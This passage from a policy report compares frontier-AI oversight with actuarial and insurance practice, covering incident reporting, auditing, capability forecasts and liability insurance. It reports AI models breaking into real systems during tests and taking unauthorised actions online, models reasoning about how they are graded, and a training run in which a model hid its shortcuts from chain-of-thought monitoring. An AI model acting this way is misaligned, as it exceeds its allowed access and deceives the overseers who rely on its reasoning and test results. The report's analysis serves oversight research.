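Regulators could also delegate the technical work, much as Florida contracts a Professional Team to inspect hurricane models. Some suitable organisations already work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its pilot assessors and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

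For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions was not public, so a regulator reading only the published report could not have checked that evidence.

These arrangements depend on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills that could strengthen outside review, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. A delegated reviewer would also need the right to see the update file before release, because even a skilled team cannot stop an update it learns about afterwards.

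### Proposals to borrow from finance

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a risk management framework common among banks and insurers to AI companies. The teams that build a system manage its risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both. Schuett argued that this could close gaps in responsibility and help boards oversee managers. The proposal concerns who should check an AI model, so a company that adopted it would still have to decide which updates to check.

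There are serious objections to applying the rest of the rulebook to AI. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance because it was too new and changing too quickly. OpenAI supports using safety cases, the structured safety arguments common in aviation and nuclear power, for frontier training. But it warns that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

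These objections are strongest against numerical limits copied from insurance. An insurer can convert a 5% limit on premium changes into dollars, but nobody knows how much an extra five points on a hacking test adds to the expected damage from cyberattacks. The objections are much weaker against keeping the old version, running both versions on the same tests, and measuring change from the last full review. A developer can do all three even if it can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

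## Outcome evidence and independent sign-off for frontier AI

An insurer can eventually compare its predictions with claims, and in the meantime a named actuary signs off on the reserves. Frontier AI has no comparable claims record. Outside experts review some developers, but they may not be allowed to publish the evidence behind their conclusions.

### Incident reports as claims data

To calculate a claim rate, an actuary needs a count of claims, a measure of exposure such as car-years, and a consistent definition of a claim. If incidents involving AI agents doubled from 10 to 20 a year while the hours the agents worked quadrupled, the incident rate would halve, but someone who saw only the count would think it had risen.

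California's SB 53 provides part of an incident count. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not include the model version or how heavily people were using the model.

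The public will learn less than the state. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* exempts the reports from public-records requests and has the office publish only anonymised totals, first due on January 1, 2027. CalMatters (2025) noted that the report would not identify the AI models involved. Readers could not calculate a rate for any one model even if they knew how many people used it.

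The legal definition is stable but narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, death or injury resulting from stolen model parameters or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a catastrophic risk means at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An incident in which a model broke into a company's database but hurt nobody would probably not qualify. New York's 72-hour deadline, which applies from January, will bring earlier notice but will not provide a measure of exposure.

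| Source | Count | Exposure | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's incident reports | Known to the state, with public totals from 2027 | Not required | Stable, but limited to very serious events |
| Public incident databases | Mostly events that reached the press | None | Depends on contributors and editors |
| Near misses that developers disclose | Depends on how hard they look | Sometimes the number of records searched | Chosen by each developer |
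| Usage figures | None | Users or requests, rarely risky actions | Differs between companies |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. An easy first step would be to add fields to the reporting form for the model version and a measure of exposure. The best measure would depend on the risk. For example, a thousand hours of an agent working with live passwords create far more opportunity for a cyberattack than a million recipe requests.

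### Four incidents and their denominators

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show how much an incident rate depends on the choice of exposure. In July, the company reported that its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents spanning six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and a search of about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

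| Count | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, although they describe almost the same events. The last rate is the least useful, because the model had no chance to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. An actuary would want to know the number of runs in which a model was trying to break into a target and had a live connection.

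The number of incidents is also uncertain. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic missed the fourth incident, from January, in its first search and found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR. Actuaries call such cases "incurred but not reported" and estimate their number from past reporting delays. That method fails here because discovery depended on a one-off search.

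The larger search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they look correlated, like insurance claims from one hailstorm.

If a type of failure has never happened, outcome data can only put an upper limit on its rate. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of releases. Suppose five developers each release 30 models a year, roughly Google's recent pace, and none of the models causes a catastrophe. After one year and 150 releases, the true rate could still be as high as 2% per release, or three catastrophes on average in the next 150. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, or 20 years at the same pace. This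 calculation also assumes that the releases are comparable, but the newest models can do things that earlier ones could not.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

Because outcomes are scarce, developers rely on tests before release. The Anthropic incidents are unusual evidence about those tests because a test accidentally became real use. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they did not try to hide what they had done.

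Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in the documents it publishes with new models. Earlier testing had therefore identified the right tendencies but had not shown how often they would lead to a break-in. Underwriters are in a similar position when they know that a driver is reckless but have no claims data on reckless drivers.

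In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. This makes it harder to blame the models' behaviour on the false description of the test. In all these cases the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the public versions.

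Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. An insurer has the same problem with a driver who is careful only while a tracking device is in the car. Researchers at OpenAI describe an increase in "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. They say metagaming is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, though it does no harm in itself.

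### How a measure can improve while the behaviour gets worse

Some developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on that model in October. The work includes a warning about this monitoring method. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts (earning a good score without properly doing the task) was also applied by mistake to the written reasoning.

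*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the answers track the true number of shortcuts, 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260:

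| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |

A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have shown a 10% improvement. The training had optimized this measure directly, and the model could improve its score by writing less about its shortcuts. Car insurers see the same effect with no-claims discounts. A driver who would lose a discount by claiming may pay for a small repair privately, so claims fall even if accidents do not.

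In a similar Google run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the company's explanation. The affected run was small and played no part in any production model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts. But they are good evidence that developers should keep at least one measure out of training, for the same reason that modellers keep hold-out data.

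### Capability forecasts that can be back-tested

People can check forecasts of AI capabilities within months, much sooner than they can check forecasts of harm. One widely used measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes later data in which it doubled about every 3.5 months.

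The first rate means growth of about 3.3 times over a year, and the second means about 10.8 times. A forecast based on the first rate would therefore have had an actual-to-expected ratio of about 3.3 after twelve months. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have sped up, but only six data points supported the faster estimate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used something close to an actuary's rolling-origin test to compare eight kinds of curve on four capability measures. The main test, chosen in advance, was forecasting six months ahead. On three measures, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

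Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test could reject steady progress on those three measures but could not determine the growth rate. The measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so an actuary would hesitate to apply the result to persuasion or biological research.

A November METR study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all scored on the same unseen code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Over the next nine months, loss would have fallen by about 0.017 at the old rate, compared with about 0.117 at the new one.

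The old forecast clearly failed, but the reason is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the line's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI called the amount of test data small.

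Two broader capability indexes stayed on trend when loss departed from its own. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Loss also does not reflect gains from later training, as the three Claude Sonnet models showed. Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength straight after pretraining, a narrower claim that is fairer to test.

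METR fitted the February break after seeing the data, so the break has yet to pass its own back-test. Forecasters could publish a prediction for the next three models, with a range, and score it when those models appear. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Even an accurate capability forecast would cover only the hazard, like the wind speed in a hurricane model, and would leave the step from hazard to damage untested.

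### Who signs, and who can discipline them

When outcomes are slow to arrive, insurance relies on a person who takes responsibility for the estimate. The closest equivalent for frontier AI so far is an outside assessment such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| | Appointed actuary | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The insurer, as employer or client | METR is a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations |
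| Access | The insurer's claims data and staff | Confidential evidence, some of which METR could not publish |
| What they sign | A personal opinion on reserves, which goes to the regulator every year | A public report in the organisation's name |
| Who can discipline them | Their professional bodies | No equivalent body |

METR looks more independent than the actuary in terms of payment, but it was less free to publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe which findings depended on the redacted material.

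Those rights are valuable because they let readers see where the published argument has gaps. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot choose between them without seeing it. Florida's review of hurricane models handles trade secrets better, because a public body can discuss them in a closed meeting before it votes. A state could similarly receive METR's full report in confidence.

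Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028. A developer that released 30 models a year would release most of them between audits, so the auditor would have to examine the release procedure and a sample of updates. If three of the 30 had skipped a required review, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one had, the chance would be 33%. Software could check all 30 for missing documents, so the auditor could spend the time judging the quality of the reviews.

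AI auditors already have some standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that certify such systems. Certification shows that a company has procedures for managing risk, but it doesn't include an opinion that a particular model is safe, or anything like the range an actuary puts around a reserve. AI auditors also have no equivalent of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), although California's AB 1405 would set standards for them.

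An auditor who depends on the developer's goodwill has reason to be cautious. LawAI points out that SB 53 gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation. A developer unhappy with a report could refuse the auditor access the following year, and no law would require it to explain why.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

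The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. An employer can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information even from a trusted evaluator, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Actuaries face the same tension, but they can ask the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline for confidential guidance before they act. AI researchers have no such body to ask when they are unsure what an evaluator may see.

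California's whistleblower law protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to colleagues with the power to act. It might not protect a researcher who spoke to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither an authority nor a colleague.

The NAIC's instructions for annual statements require an insurer whose board replaces its appointed actuary to notify the state within five business days. Within ten more business days, the insurer must report whether it and the former actuary disagreed about the actuarial opinion in the previous 24 months. It must also ask the former actuary to confirm in writing whether that account is correct, and send the reply to the state.

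A similar rule for AI would require each developer to name the people who sign its risk reports. The three researchers may not have signed any. The rule would not stop a company from dismissing anyone, but the regulator would receive both accounts within weeks and could ask for the documents.

### Insurers as supervisors of AI

Some people hope that liability insurers could do much of this work. *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argues that insurers who pay for AI failures would have a strong reason to set standards, demand audits and charge careless companies more. Kvist and Dattani's company, AIUC, sells insurance for AI agents along with standards and audits. US fire insurers set a precedent when they supported early safety testing of electrical products at Underwriters Laboratories.

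Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the firm Armilla, that can pay legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. This type of policy suits a chatbot with a measurable error rate. The insurer needs to know which version it assessed, so an unannounced update by the vendor could cause a dispute over whether the tool had deteriorated or the customer was using a different version.

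Other insurers have been taking steps to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusion.

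The lack of loss history is a serious objection, but insurers covered satellites and cyberattacks before they had much data by charging high prices and setting low coverage limits. For common errors such as wrong refunds, an insurer might collect the 1,082 claims needed for full credibility fairly quickly. Those claims would come from many model versions, however, so the insurer would have to judge whether data from old versions still applied.

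Correlated losses are harder to manage. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, and $130 million would nearly always cover a year's claims. If all the companies rent the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Diversifying across industries would not help if the customers shared a vendor.

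Extreme losses undermine the argument that insurers would police developers. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has a financial reason to make accidents less likely, but not to limit damages beyond $1 billion. The developer likewise has no financial incentive to limit damages beyond the value of its assets.

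In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could award punitive damages for the risk that did not materialise. Developers would then pay for extreme risks while they still had the money. Weil would also require them to carry insurance. Courts would need an estimate of how close the accident came to a catastrophe, and incident data cannot yet provide one.

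The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant operators buy private insurance and must pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps their total liability. Insurers inspect the plants they cover, but the government still licenses and inspects every reactor because the public would bear losses above the cap.
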